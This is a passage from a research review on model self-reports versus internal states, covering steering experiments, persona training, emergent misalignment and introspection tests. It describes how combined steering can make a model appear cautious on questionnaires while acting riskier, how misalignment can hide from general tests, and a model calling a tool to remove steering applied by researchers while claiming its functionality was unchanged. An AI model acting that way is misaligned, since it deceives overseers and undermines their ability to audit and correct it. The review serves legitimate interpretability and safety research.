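Self-description and behaviour can be moved separately, at least in small open models tested on risk-taking. Kocielnik and colleagues found some directions that changed the models' self-reported willingness to take risks without changing how they played gambling games, and others that changed their play without changing their self-reports. Combining the two kinds could make a model's self-reports more cautious while making its behaviour riskier.

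Steering helps to test whether a mismatch between self-description and behaviour is an artefact of the questionnaire and the task, because a researcher can add the same direction in both settings and see which answers change. Earlier studies, which had to rely on prompts alone, found that self-descriptions were often a poor guide to behaviour but matched it under some conditions.

### Personality questionnaires

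Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 chat models two questionnaires, one on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one on self-regulation. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. To measure sycophancy, for example, the researchers asked a model about a moral dilemma, then asked again with a conflicting opinion from the user and checked whether the model changed its answer.

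Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from human studies, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the largest models did better, but only Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model, at 82%, was clearly above chance.

Han and colleagues also used system prompts to give models an agreeable or a self-controlled personality. They then used regression to test how well the models' questionnaire answers and behaviour each predicted whether the prompt was present, with a coefficient of 0 meaning no predictive value. Depending on the wording of the agreeable prompt, the coefficient was 3.6 to 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness but only −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy. The self-control prompt also changed the questionnaire answers but had no detectable effect on risk-taking.

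The mismatch between self-description and behaviour may come partly from the questionnaires. Big Five traits are deliberately broad, and their correlations with specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20 even in people. For example, a person can be agreeable without changing their mind about a moral dilemma whenever someone disagrees.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked models about specific intentions instead. They asked, for instance, whether a model intended to flip cards carefully in a particular game, whereas a Big Five item might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious". They tested 11 models on four tasks and repeated each test with different random seeds, sampling settings and system prompts. A positive correlation means, for example, that a model behaved more cautiously in the runs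 where it had reported a more cautious intention.

| Task | Questionnaire and task in the same conversation | In separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, the correlation between models' stated intentions and their behaviour averaged 0.40 on the three tasks other than implicit bias, similar to what studies of people find. On those tasks, correlations with behaviour were only 0.06 to 0.07 for even the best Big Five traits. On the implicit bias task, models instead gave more stereotyped answers in the runs where they had reported a stronger intention to avoid bias.

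When the questionnaire and task were in separate conversations, 9 of the 11 models no longer had a positive correlation overall. The exceptions were Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B. The honesty result is the best evidence here that a stated attitude can predict behaviour elsewhere, and the honesty task is also the closest of these tasks to a principle such as "I do not assert falsehoods". But it tested only a narrow part of honesty, how models stated and revised their confidence in their answers, and a few models account for most of the result.

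A questionnaire can create the agreement between self-description and behaviour that it seems to measure. Across runs, models' sycophancy after the questionnaire was almost uncorrelated with their sycophancy without it (−0.02). In Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model, the ranking of runs almost reversed. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it. So if a user asks about a principle mid-conversation, the model may follow that principle more closely for a while just because the question is in its context.

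They also tried giving the models detailed character descriptions. These made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of model-task pairs, but didn't restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it.

### Building directions for risk

For the steering study, Kocielnik and colleagues used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families. They measured behaviour with two games. In the Columbia Card Task, the prompt gives the stakes and the number of losing cards in a set of 32 face-down cards, and the model outputs how many of the 32 it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the model outputs how many times it would pump a balloon that earns money with each pump but may burst.

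They measured self-report with two questionnaires. One was a Big Five questionnaire, scored for a profile associated with risk-taking in people. The other asked how willing the respondent was to do 30 risky activities. In both the games and the questionnaires, they used the probabilities of all possible answers instead of sampling one.

They built directions in nine ways, which fall into four groups:

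- **Risk descriptions** contrast a risk-taker, such as someone who goes skydiving without hesitation, with a cautious person.
- **Big Five profiles** contrast broad personalities, such as outgoing and careless with reserved and organised, and never mention risk.
- **Task instructions** contrast orders or intentions for a particular game, such as to flip as many cards as possible or very few.
- **Own choices** use no description or instruction about risk. The researchers showed a model many versions of a game, sorted them by how many cards it was inclined to turn over, and contrasted its activations on the two halves.

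### The control band

Adding anything large to a model's activations can disturb its answers, so a change after steering doesn't prove that the direction has anything to do with risk. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore also steered each model along eight random directions at matching strengths. They measured each effect as follows:

swing = score with the direction added − score with the direction subtracted

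effect = swing / standard deviation of the swings from random directions

If the random swings had a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, a swing of 1.4 would be an effect of 7 standard deviations. To clear the control, an effect had to be more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random swing, in the intended direction. This is stricter than checking whether the effect differs from zero, because with 20 test conditions per direction, an effect of a fraction of a card could differ reliably from zero.

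These are the median effects for each group:

| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Risk descriptions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risky activities) |

Steering with directions built from risk descriptions and Big Five profiles affected self-report more than the control did in 31 of 40 tests, each a combination of method, model and questionnaire. It didn't affect behaviour more than the control did in any of 40 tests. At up to eight times the standard steering strength, the average effect on behaviour stayed within the control range. When the researchers steered Qwen towards a risk-taking character at double the standard strength, it became more cautious in the card game.

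Directions built from a model's own choices changed behaviour more than the control did in all 16 tests, but their typical effect on self-report was too small to distinguish from that of random directions. This looks like the case that matters most for auditing, where a model's behaviour changes but its self-description doesn't.

However, these directions kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers applied them to the other game. They may therefore represent something closer to "turn over more cards" than to a general taste for risk, in which case they would not be expected to change whether the model says it would go skydiving. The result for personality descriptions is harder to explain this way, because those directions changed broad self-descriptions but had little effect in either game.

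### Did task instructions reach both?

Directions built from task instructions cleared the control in 11 of 16 tests of behaviour and 24 of 32 tests of self-report. They may not capture a disposition that controls both, because an instruction to flip as many cards as possible is about quantity as well as risk. Kocielnik and colleagues built another direction from "Always turn over many cards" and its opposite, which don't mention risk, and it had a larger effect on the card game than the direction built from instructions to take risks.

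They made twelve directions for surface features like this one and removed them from the steering directions by projection. If v is a steering direction and q is an unwanted direction of length 1, the operation is:

v ← v − (v·q) × q

For example, if v is (3, 4) and q is (1, 0), then v·q is 3 and the result is (0, 4), which has no component along q. After they removed all twelve, the task-instruction directions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, which no longer exceeded the control, while the own-choice directions kept 74%.

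In contrast, removing the directions that moved self-report left at least 92% of either group's effect on behaviour intact. This suggests that self-report and behaviour depend on different internal representations, at least for risk-taking in these models.

### Saying one thing and doing another

If two directions are nearly independent, a researcher can combine them. Kocielnik and colleagues took a direction that moved behaviour, B, and one that moved self-report, S, and mixed them:

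combined direction = (1 − β) × B ± β × S

β sets the share of the self-report direction, and the researchers rescale the result to a standard length. If B is (1, 0), S is (0, 1) and β is 0.5, the plus sign gives (0.5, 0.5), which pushes the model towards more risk in both the game and the questionnaire. The minus sign gives (0.5, −0.5), which pushes it towards riskier play in the game and a more cautious self-description.

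With the plus sign, behaviour and self-report moved the same way in 91% of cases. With the minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases on average (69% to 89% depending on the model). In some models the two were slightly harder to separate because the behaviour direction also shifted self-report the same way, but this link was too weak to prevent the mismatch. Someone with access to the activations could therefore make a model look safer on a questionnaire while making it act less safely.

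The games are a limited measure of behaviour. The model states a number once, in a game with no real stakes, which is closer to answering a questionnaire than to spending a client's money over a hundred steps. The balloon results also rest on answers that had only about 4% of the total probability, because the models rarely replied with a bare number.

### Hidden changes that affect later choices

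A change in activations can also affect later behaviour without altering any of the text. Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested this in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, using a direction for valence (how good or bad a state is). They took the average activations for passages about states such as contentment and relief, then subtracted the average for passages about states such as dread and frustration.

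Berg and Kaiser had models describe two places with meaningless names, such as Zone W6 and Zone H0, six times each without steering. They then fed the finished text back through the model, steering the model only during the turns about one zone. As a model processes text, the software stores some of the results for each token in the KV cache so that later tokens can use them. The steering changed this cache, but the text of the conversation stayed the same. They then turned the steering off and asked which zone the model would continue in.

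Positive steering made the model favour the steered zone and negative steering made it favour the other, with stronger effects at higher doses. The effect was robust in five of the seven open models. Berg and Kaiser measured it with a choice margin:

margin = log(probability of the steered zone) − log(probability of the other zone)

In one published example, positive steering raised the margin from 1.78 to 3.53, so the odds in favour of the steered zone rose from about 6:1 to about 34:1. The model would probably have chosen that zone without steering.

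Someone who read only the transcript could not have predicted this difference. The model seems to have treated the zone itself as good or bad, and the result doesn't show that it remembered feeling good there. When the passages instead described a visit by a person called Maya, steering during her visits changed the model's choice by about as much.

### Removing negative steering

Berg and Kaiser also gave OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a chance to remove the steering. They told it that they were adjusting its internal processing but not what the adjustment did. After two steered replies, they gave it eight rounds in which it could use two tools, one that would clear any adjustment from its next reply and another that would apply the adjustment. The first round had no steering, but after that steering was on by default.

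The model called the reset tool on about 35% of turns with negative steering at the full dose and about 21% at half that dose, but on only 4% to 5% of turns with positive steering.

A model might also call the tool in response to any interference with its processing, negative or not. To test this, Berg and Kaiser repeated the experiment with 16 random directions of the same size. The model removed these about 7% of the time, so general disruption explains only a small part of the 35%.

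In one published transcript, the model writes "I do not have personal experiences" in the same turn in which it calls the reset tool. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because a thermostat also acts to end a state without experiencing it. The model had also made the same denial before any steering began. Its claim in that turn that "my functionality remains the same" is more telling, because the researchers were steering the model when it wrote this. But this is a single transcript, chosen as an illustration.

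Berg and Kaiser say that their results don't establish that the model experiences anything. The tool results also don't establish what caused the behaviour. Negative steering can make a model's replies gloomier, and the model may be reacting to its own words rather than to a hidden state. The model was also still being steered when it chose whether to call the tool, so the steering might have directly made words like "reset" more likely. The zone experiment avoids both problems, but Berg and Kaiser ran the tool experiment only in its simpler form and on one model.

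The model didn't clearly seek out positive states, either. After the full positive dose, it applied positive steering to itself at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when it had not been steered before. This difference could easily be due to chance.

### From steering to ordinary conversations

A model's conduct can therefore change while its self-description stays the same, but steering can produce combinations of the two that a conversation never would. In the risk study, the standard dose shifted activations along the direction by one standard deviation of their usual variation. A shift of that size may be ordinary for one layer, but the researchers applied it at every token and in up to nine layers at once. In the valence study, the full dose for OLMo-2-32B was 30% of the typical size of its activations at the middle layer.

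Prompts are closer to what happens in a conversation, and Kocielnik and colleagues tested these too. They gave the models the same descriptions and instructions as system prompts and computed how much of the total effect fell on behaviour:

behavioural share = effect on behaviour / (size of effect on behaviour + size of effect on self-report)

A share of 0.5 means that self-description and behaviour changed equally. The median was 0.51 for task instructions but only 0.15 for descriptions of a person, so telling a model that it is a risk-taker still mostly changed what it said about itself. The separation was less extreme with prompts than with steering, but it still occurred, so it isn't just an artefact of steering.

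In that test, self-description changed more than conduct, but the chakra case requires the reverse. There is some evidence that ordinary text can do this. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, debates changed Claude 4 Sonnet's behaviour more often than its stated beliefs. But Kocielnik and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained to make risky choices came to describe themselves as risk-seeking, so changing a model's conduct can also change its self-description.

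To find out which is more common, researchers could measure how far ordinary conversations move a model along the directions that change its behaviour. They could then ask the model about itself on a separate branch of each conversation.

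## Can a model's words change while its representation of the facts stays put?

A model's words can change a lot while its representation of the facts changes little. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures, and the model took on the characters convincingly. But its truth scores for the characters' false beliefs hardly rose, and it usually dropped those beliefs when challenged. In the chakra case, by contrast, the representation changes while the words stay the same.

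The same study found larger changes in truth scores after more intensive character training and after training on harmful examples.

### Fifteen characters and their false beliefs

Ten of the characters were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 claims that are false today but the character would have believed. It also wrote 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected, such as invented historical events and errors already corrected by the character's time.

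Both sets of claims are false, so if playing Darwin made the model's truth scores less reliable in general, the scores should rise for both sets. If the role instead led the model to represent the world more as Darwin saw it, the scores should rise only for the claims he believed.

Sturgeon and colleagues also adapted two behavioural tests from earlier work on how deeply a model believes facts that researchers have trained into it. In the challenge test, they insert a false claim into the conversation as if the model had just made it, then reply "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model decides whether the tested model's next reply defends the claim. In the reasoning test, they ask a question whose answer depends on the claim. For example, after a claim that a luminiferous aether carries light, they might ask whether light could cross a space with nothing in it.

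### From a prompt to character training

The simplest way to create a character was a system prompt that gave its identity, era, way of speaking and limits of knowledge. Another method placed up to 32 short questions and answers about the character's life before the test without naming the character, so the model had to infer who was speaking. Neither method changes the model's weights.

Persona fine-tuning does change them. For each character, the researchers trained the model on 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in that character's voice. The published examples for Darwin cover who he is, whether people can truly change, and which smells bring back memories.

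The most intensive method came from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025). It starts with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements describing the character. A second model reads the constitution and answers a large set of prompts in character, while the model under training answers the same prompts as itself. Training then makes the in-character answers more likely and the model's own answers less likely. Finally, the model writes about its own character and holds conversations with itself, and the researchers train it on the resulting texts, 12,000 for each character in the original work.

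Maiya and colleagues mainly wanted to change a model's manner. When asked where to buy steroids, their caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined to help, each in its own style. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote constitutions covering a historical character's worldview as well as its voice, which gave more reason to expect a change in how the model represents facts.

Small shifts in truth scores would mean little if the model had never taken on the character. Llama answered questions about its identity in character 100% of the time with the system prompt, 98.4% after persona fine-tuning, and only 50.4% with the 32 questions and answers.

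### What moved and what didn't

The table shows the main results for Llama 3.3 70B. The lifts use the calibrated scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

| Training | Lift in truth score | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

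These rows are not fully comparable. The 0.05 is the rise in the character's false beliefs, and the 0.124 is their rise relative to the matched falsehoods, measured at layer 30. The 0.28 covers only claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the two percentages beside it cover all 13 categories of claim in the emergent misalignment tests.

After persona fine-tuning, the character's false beliefs averaged 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims that were accepted in the character's time and are still true. Training added only 0.05, so the false beliefs started at about 0.38. Llama therefore didn't represent them as plainly false even before training, perhaps because outdated science sounds more plausible than an ordinary falsehood.

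The fine-tuned model often stayed in character while giving up the claim. It defended claims 64.9% of the time when they were true in both eras, so it wasn't giving in to every challenge. It defended the matched falsehoods only 0.5% of the time, so training had made it somewhat more willing to stand by what the character believed.

Prompts had a less obvious effect. With a system prompt, the raw truth scores at layer 30 fell for every kind of statement, but they fell less for the character's false beliefs (0.91) than for the truths of the era (1.61) or the matched falsehoods (1.88). Much of this effect may not depend on the particular character, because 32 facts from other characters' lives produced a gap of 0.67 between the two sets of falsehoods, compared with 0.88 for facts about the right character.

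Open Character Training changed the representation more clearly. The gain over the matched falsehoods was 0.201 at layer 56, the more reliable layer for statements inside a chat. The refitted probe could have been detecting what people of the era believed rather than what is true. When Sturgeon and colleagues removed the direction that separates the two sets of falsehoods, 61% of that gain remained.

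The behavioural results for this method are harder to interpret because the system prompt describing the character stayed in place during the tests. A model playing Darwin well would defend the aether whether or not it represented the claim as true. A defence rate of 62.3% could therefore reflect better role-play, a change in how the model represents the claim, or both.

Words and truth scores were related, however. The persona fine-tuned models defended claims about 7% of the time when the truth score was one standard deviation below the mean, and 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above. The correlation was only 0.21, so defending a claim is weak evidence about the claim's score.

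### Emergent misalignment

For the comparison with emergent misalignment, Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on bad medical advice. The model then gave clearly misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions on other subjects, so someone who asked it a few questions probably wouldn't have noticed anything wrong.

Its truth scores had still changed on subjects largely unrelated to medicine. They rose by 0.29 for statements denying historical atrocities and by 0.27 for statements praising the people responsible, but by only 0.01 for ordinary factual errors.

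Emergent misalignment also changed the scores more than role play did with the same amount of training. The researchers trained one Llama model on 7,049 answers in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace and another on 7,049 pieces of bad medical advice. The score for the Lovelace model's false beliefs rose by 0.17, and the model defended 3.3% of them. The score for the medical-advice model's historical falsehoods rose by 0.44, and the model defended 45.8% of them.

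A model that defends a false claim may not represent it as any truer than before, so the 56% defence rate in the table is less informative than it looks. The misaligned models often defended false claims in every category, including claims such as "Paris is the capital of Germany", even though truth scores for such claims had barely moved. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret this as a general rigidity about whatever the model has just said. Rigidity can't be the whole explanation, since the Llama model defended falsehoods more often than truths (56% against 35%).

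#### Did the truth direction rotate?

Training on bad medical advice rotated the truth direction more in two Qwen models than in Llama, with cosine similarities of 0.35 and 0.49 compared with 0.58. Persona fine-tuning rotated Llama's truth direction much less (0.97 at layer 30 and 0.82 at layer 56). Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona fine-tuning steers the model toward a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's worldview.

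At layer 56, Open Character Training rotated Llama's truth direction more (average cosine 0.40) than emergent misalignment did. A large rotation is therefore not specific to emergent misalignment.

The rotation also doesn't explain the rise in truth scores, since the score for atrocity denial rose more under the original probe (0.48) than under the refitted one (0.29).

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) seems to disagree about the rotation, concluding that emergent misalignment does not rotate the honesty direction. In its experiment, training on risky financial advice lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with an honesty direction taken from the original model then raised the score to as much as 79.4%.

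I don't think that conclusion follows.

A direction can rotate quite far and still work for steering. If the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.58, a push of 10 along the old one is also a push of 5.8 along the new one. Honesty and truth may also have different directions, since a model can represent a claim as false and still assert it.

#### How stable is the change?

Other work partly supports the idea that emergent misalignment is a consistent internal change. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that researchers have found similar directions for misalignment in independently trained models, and that steering along them affects behaviour. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), some researchers explain the behaviour as a change of persona, which would make it related to persona drift, except that its cause is in the weights.

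*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. In its experiments, a small number of good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, and changes inside the model went back and forth whether its behaviour was improving or worsening. The paper suggests that the effect may partly come from quirks of the training data and the tests. It measured the size of training gradients and the similarity between weight updates, not truth scores, so its results don't contradict the lifts in Llama, but they are a reason to doubt that those lifts would survive further training.

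### Why didn't role play flip the facts?

Lampinen and colleagues found that a conversation could reverse a model's factuality scores, while Sturgeon and colleagues found that playing a character barely changed them. Oddly, both groups explain these different results by role play. Lampinen and colleagues say the scores reverse because the model is role-playing a position, without any deeper change in what it knows, while Sturgeon and colleagues say the scores barely change because the model is only playing a character.

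No published study appears to have run both experiments with the same model and probe. The explanations below are therefore inferences from the two groups' study designs, aided by von Klinski and colleagues' later tests of characters with false beliefs.

The choice of model is unlikely to fully explain the difference, although the flips came from Gemma 3 27B and the stable scores mainly from Llama 3.3 70B. Von Klinski and colleagues tested the same Gemma model with short prompts, such as one that makes it a staunch flat-earther. Their probe ranked true answers above false ones about 90% of the time, even when both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt. It did worst on a wizard from the Harry Potter books, at 69%. A short prompt therefore doesn't usually reverse Gemma's truth scores.

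The two groups also read the activations at different places. Lampinen and colleagues read them at a "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's reply, while Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a claim in the user's message. A model playing Darwin need not represent a user's claim as Darwin would, and von Klinski and colleagues point out that this set-up doesn't show whether the model would make the claim itself. However, the results changed little when Sturgeon and colleagues moved the claims into the assistant's turn, and the tests on Gemma used answers the model had written in character.

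A more serious concern is that a weak probe could miss a real change and make role play look shallower than it is. Von Klinski and colleagues tried a probe similar to the one Sturgeon and colleagues used on Llama's answers in character. It ranked true answers above false ones only 63% of the time, not far above chance. Reading the probe at the marker that ends the turn, instead of at the end of the claim, raised this to 90% with the same training data.

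Two things count against this explanation. The weak version used layer 18, much earlier than the layer 56 that Sturgeon and colleagues relied on. The later study's best probe also showed little sign that a character prompt reverses Llama's representation of the facts.

The most likely explanation seems to be what the model has already said in the conversation. By the end of the chakra transcript, the assistant had been making claims about chakras for several turns. In the other study, the system prompts described a character but didn't have it argue for the aether, and the 32 questions and answers were about the character's life. This would also explain why scores for generic questions stayed roughly the same in the long conversations.

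If this is right, the two findings are compatible. Taking on a character would change a model's representation of a claim only a little, but arguing for the claim in character over several turns could change it much more. The subject matter is a less likely explanation for the difference. Questions about a model's own consciousness are unusual, but the chakra scores flipped too.

The two measures may also exaggerate the disagreement. Lampinen and colleagues compared both answers to the same question, so they could see one overtake the other. Sturgeon and colleagues didn't pair each of a character's beliefs with its denial, so a small increase doesn't show whether a belief overtook its denial.

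A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could prompt Gemma 3 27B to play Darwin and defend the aether for ten turns. At each turn, they could use separate branches of the conversation to score claims about the aether and claims about other Victorian errors that nobody had mentioned. If only the aether claims flipped, that would suggest the cause was what the model had argued for rather than the character it was playing.

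### What an observer can tell from the words

A model's words alone don't show whether its representation of the facts has changed. A model playing Darwin can assert that the aether exists while its truth score for the claim hardly changes. Conversely, a model trained on bad medical advice can still answer most questions normally after its scores for atrocity denial have risen.

Asking more questions helps only if some of them cover the contexts in which the model misbehaves. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes earlier work on models that were misaligned only in certain contexts. Mixing harmless examples into the training data, or training on harmless examples afterwards, hid the problem from general tests, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the harmful examples from their training.

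## Why might a model fail to notice that its representations have changed?

No published study appears to have tested why a model would repeat a principle after a concept behind it has shifted. There are four plausible explanations, and more than one could be true:

- The model learned the statement in training and repeats it without drawing on the activations that have changed.
- It draws on its current activations but doesn't compare them with earlier ones.
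- The statement is still true by the model's current standard, because "falsehood" now covers fewer claims.
- Its activations contain information about the change, but that information doesn't reach the answer.

There is some evidence that models repeat learned statements, and stronger evidence that information inside a model can fail to reach its answers, though the latter comes from other kinds of self-report. It is mostly conjecture that models don't compare their current representations with earlier ones, or that a word like "falsehood" comes to cover fewer claims.

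### When a self-report counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose that a self-report is introspective if it is accurate and the internal state or mechanism it describes helped cause the report. In one of their two examples, they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model can't do. They conclude that the model was most likely imitating how people describe their writing.

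In their other example, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and the model can't read the setting directly. At a low temperature, the model described its recent responses as consistent and estimated that the setting was relatively low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the estimate. At a high temperature, the same prompt didn't produce an accurate report.

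*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, sets a stricter standard for introspection. The state a model reports must influence the report internally, so a model that works out its state by reading its own replies doesn't qualify. The model must also register the state before putting it into words, though Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models do this.

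The two standards would give different results for some versions of the chakra case. For example, at turn 15 the model might reread its first answer, see that it has since said the opposite, and report that its view has changed. That report could meet Comșa and Shanahan's standard but not Lindsey's, though it would still be useful to the user.

### Principles learned in training

"I do not assert falsehoods" may be a general claim that the model learned in training, like the denials of sentience that Kaiser and Enderby studied. That claim needn't change when the model's representation of chakras does. In Lindsey's example, a model correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model without examining its own architecture.

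Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, suggest that a model with hidden behaviours tends to answer general questions about its behaviour with standard assistant claims, such as "I am helpful and harmless". This intuition motivates their method, but they did not test it separately.

The coding sessions studied by Ding and colleagues also fit this explanation, since answers about identity barely changed while tone and preferences did.

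But self-descriptions can change. Models trained to make risky choices have later described themselves as risk-seeking. Researchers can use steering to test whether a statement depends on a particular internal state, and Lindsey tried this with something simpler than a principle.

### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 words by recording a Claude model's activations in response to "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracting the average activations for other words. He told the model that he could inject thoughts into its activations, steered it with one of these vectors, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model succeeded only if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then named the word.

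Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect a thought. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

Failures to detect injected concepts are at least as relevant here as the successes. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected the model's words, but the model denied detecting it. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, only 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. A user chatting about chakras wouldn't have told the model to look for a change either.

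Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). At its best layer for each measure, Qwen3 235B detected an injection in 53.9% of usable replies but named the right concept in only 13.9%. The figures for Llama 3.1 405B were 31.7% and 12.9%.

The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected word. About three-quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald also made the injected word appear as the model's previous reply, which improved the model's ability to name the word more than its ability to detect the injection, at every layer. They conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that a model can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. The model then makes up a plausible answer.

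Some of the detections may come from a tendency to say yes to such questions. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it also reported feeling as if it had hands 29% of the time. It reported an injected thought more often than that at the same setting, so Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real.

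In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without intervening on its activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. Singh and colleagues argue that the models were detecting an unusual state rather than an intervention.

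A general alarm of this kind could still be useful for representational shift, because an ordinary conversation doesn't inject anything, but it might not go off. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) describes detection as recognising whether the model's internal state is consistent with the rest of the context. After fourteen turns of mysticism, mystical activations are consistent with the context, because the context produced them. If the alarm relies on this comparison, it might never detect a gradual shift. This is an inference, since these experiments used sudden injections.

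Persona drift might also make a model less reliable at detecting changes in its representations. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B detected injected changes best in the usual chat format. When they swapped or removed the user and assistant roles, the model detected injections less well but raised no false alarms. When they presented the exchange as a dialogue between named characters or asked for a story about an AI, it reported injections that had not happened. They did not test models that had drifted during a conversation.

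### Predicting behaviour and reading scores

Two other kinds of experiment seemed to show that models have access to their own states. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first one's responses. The first model predicted its own responses better than the second model did.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that this advantage could come from differences between the models rather than from introspection. Singh and colleagues add that a model could predict its answer by simulating how it would respond, without representing anything about its own state. This simulation wouldn't reveal a shift. At turn 15, the model could correctly predict that it will endorse the chakra claim without indicating that it would have rejected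 the claim at turn 1.

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could report scores along a direction. For one direction, they used an ethics dataset to fit a probe that separated sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" from innocent ones. They divided the probe scores into two groups and showed Llama 3.1 8B a series of sentences with their group labels. The model then labeled new sentences considerably better than chance.

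But a reader with no access to the activations could also predict the labels, because they largely depend on whether the sentence describes something wrong. To remove this clue, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before fitting the probe. The resulting direction was arbitrary, but each sentence still had a real score along it. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common label.

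They raised a similar objection to *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, 2026). In that study, a prompt contradicted a fact the model knew, for example by saying that Rome is the capital of France, and the model had to report which belief was stronger in its activations. Across two models, accuracy was between 42% and 54% on a task with three possible labels. Simple classifiers that saw only a pair of names, such as France and Rome, did at least as well in every comparison.

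Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also changed the activations directly and report that the models' answers changed too. This shows that the answers depended on the activations, but not that the models were introspecting. Singh and colleagues note, in discussing what would count as evidence, that everything a model writes depends on its activations. A model also uses its activations to classify a film review as positive, which does not require introspection.

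Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could raise or lower their scores on request. Later tests have been more cautious, because a model can do this simply by choosing sentences that tend to get the requested score. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) used stricter controls on four open models and found significant effects in only some settings. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes this strategy from two kinds of real control, in which a model uses access to its own activations to choose sentences, or changes how it processes a sentence that someone else wrote.

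### No comparison with an earlier state

At turn 15, a model can still use what it computed at turn 1, because attention can retrieve the results stored for every earlier token and later text doesn't alter them. In the chakra case, the user asked about the heart chakra at turn 1, so the stored results from that turn still reflect the old, non-factual representation. If the claim had first come up at turn 15, the model would have had no earlier representation of it to retrieve.

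Models do sometimes use these stored results when they report on themselves. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, "bread", as Claude Opus 4.1's reply to a prompt, then asked the model about it. The model said that the reply was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that reply, the model accepted it as intentional. The conversation was the same in both cases, so the different answers must have come from the earlier activations.

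Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found something similar in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. They steered the model only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance, and turned the steering off before asking about it. The model could still detect the steering under some prompts, so it must have been using information stored from the first exchange.

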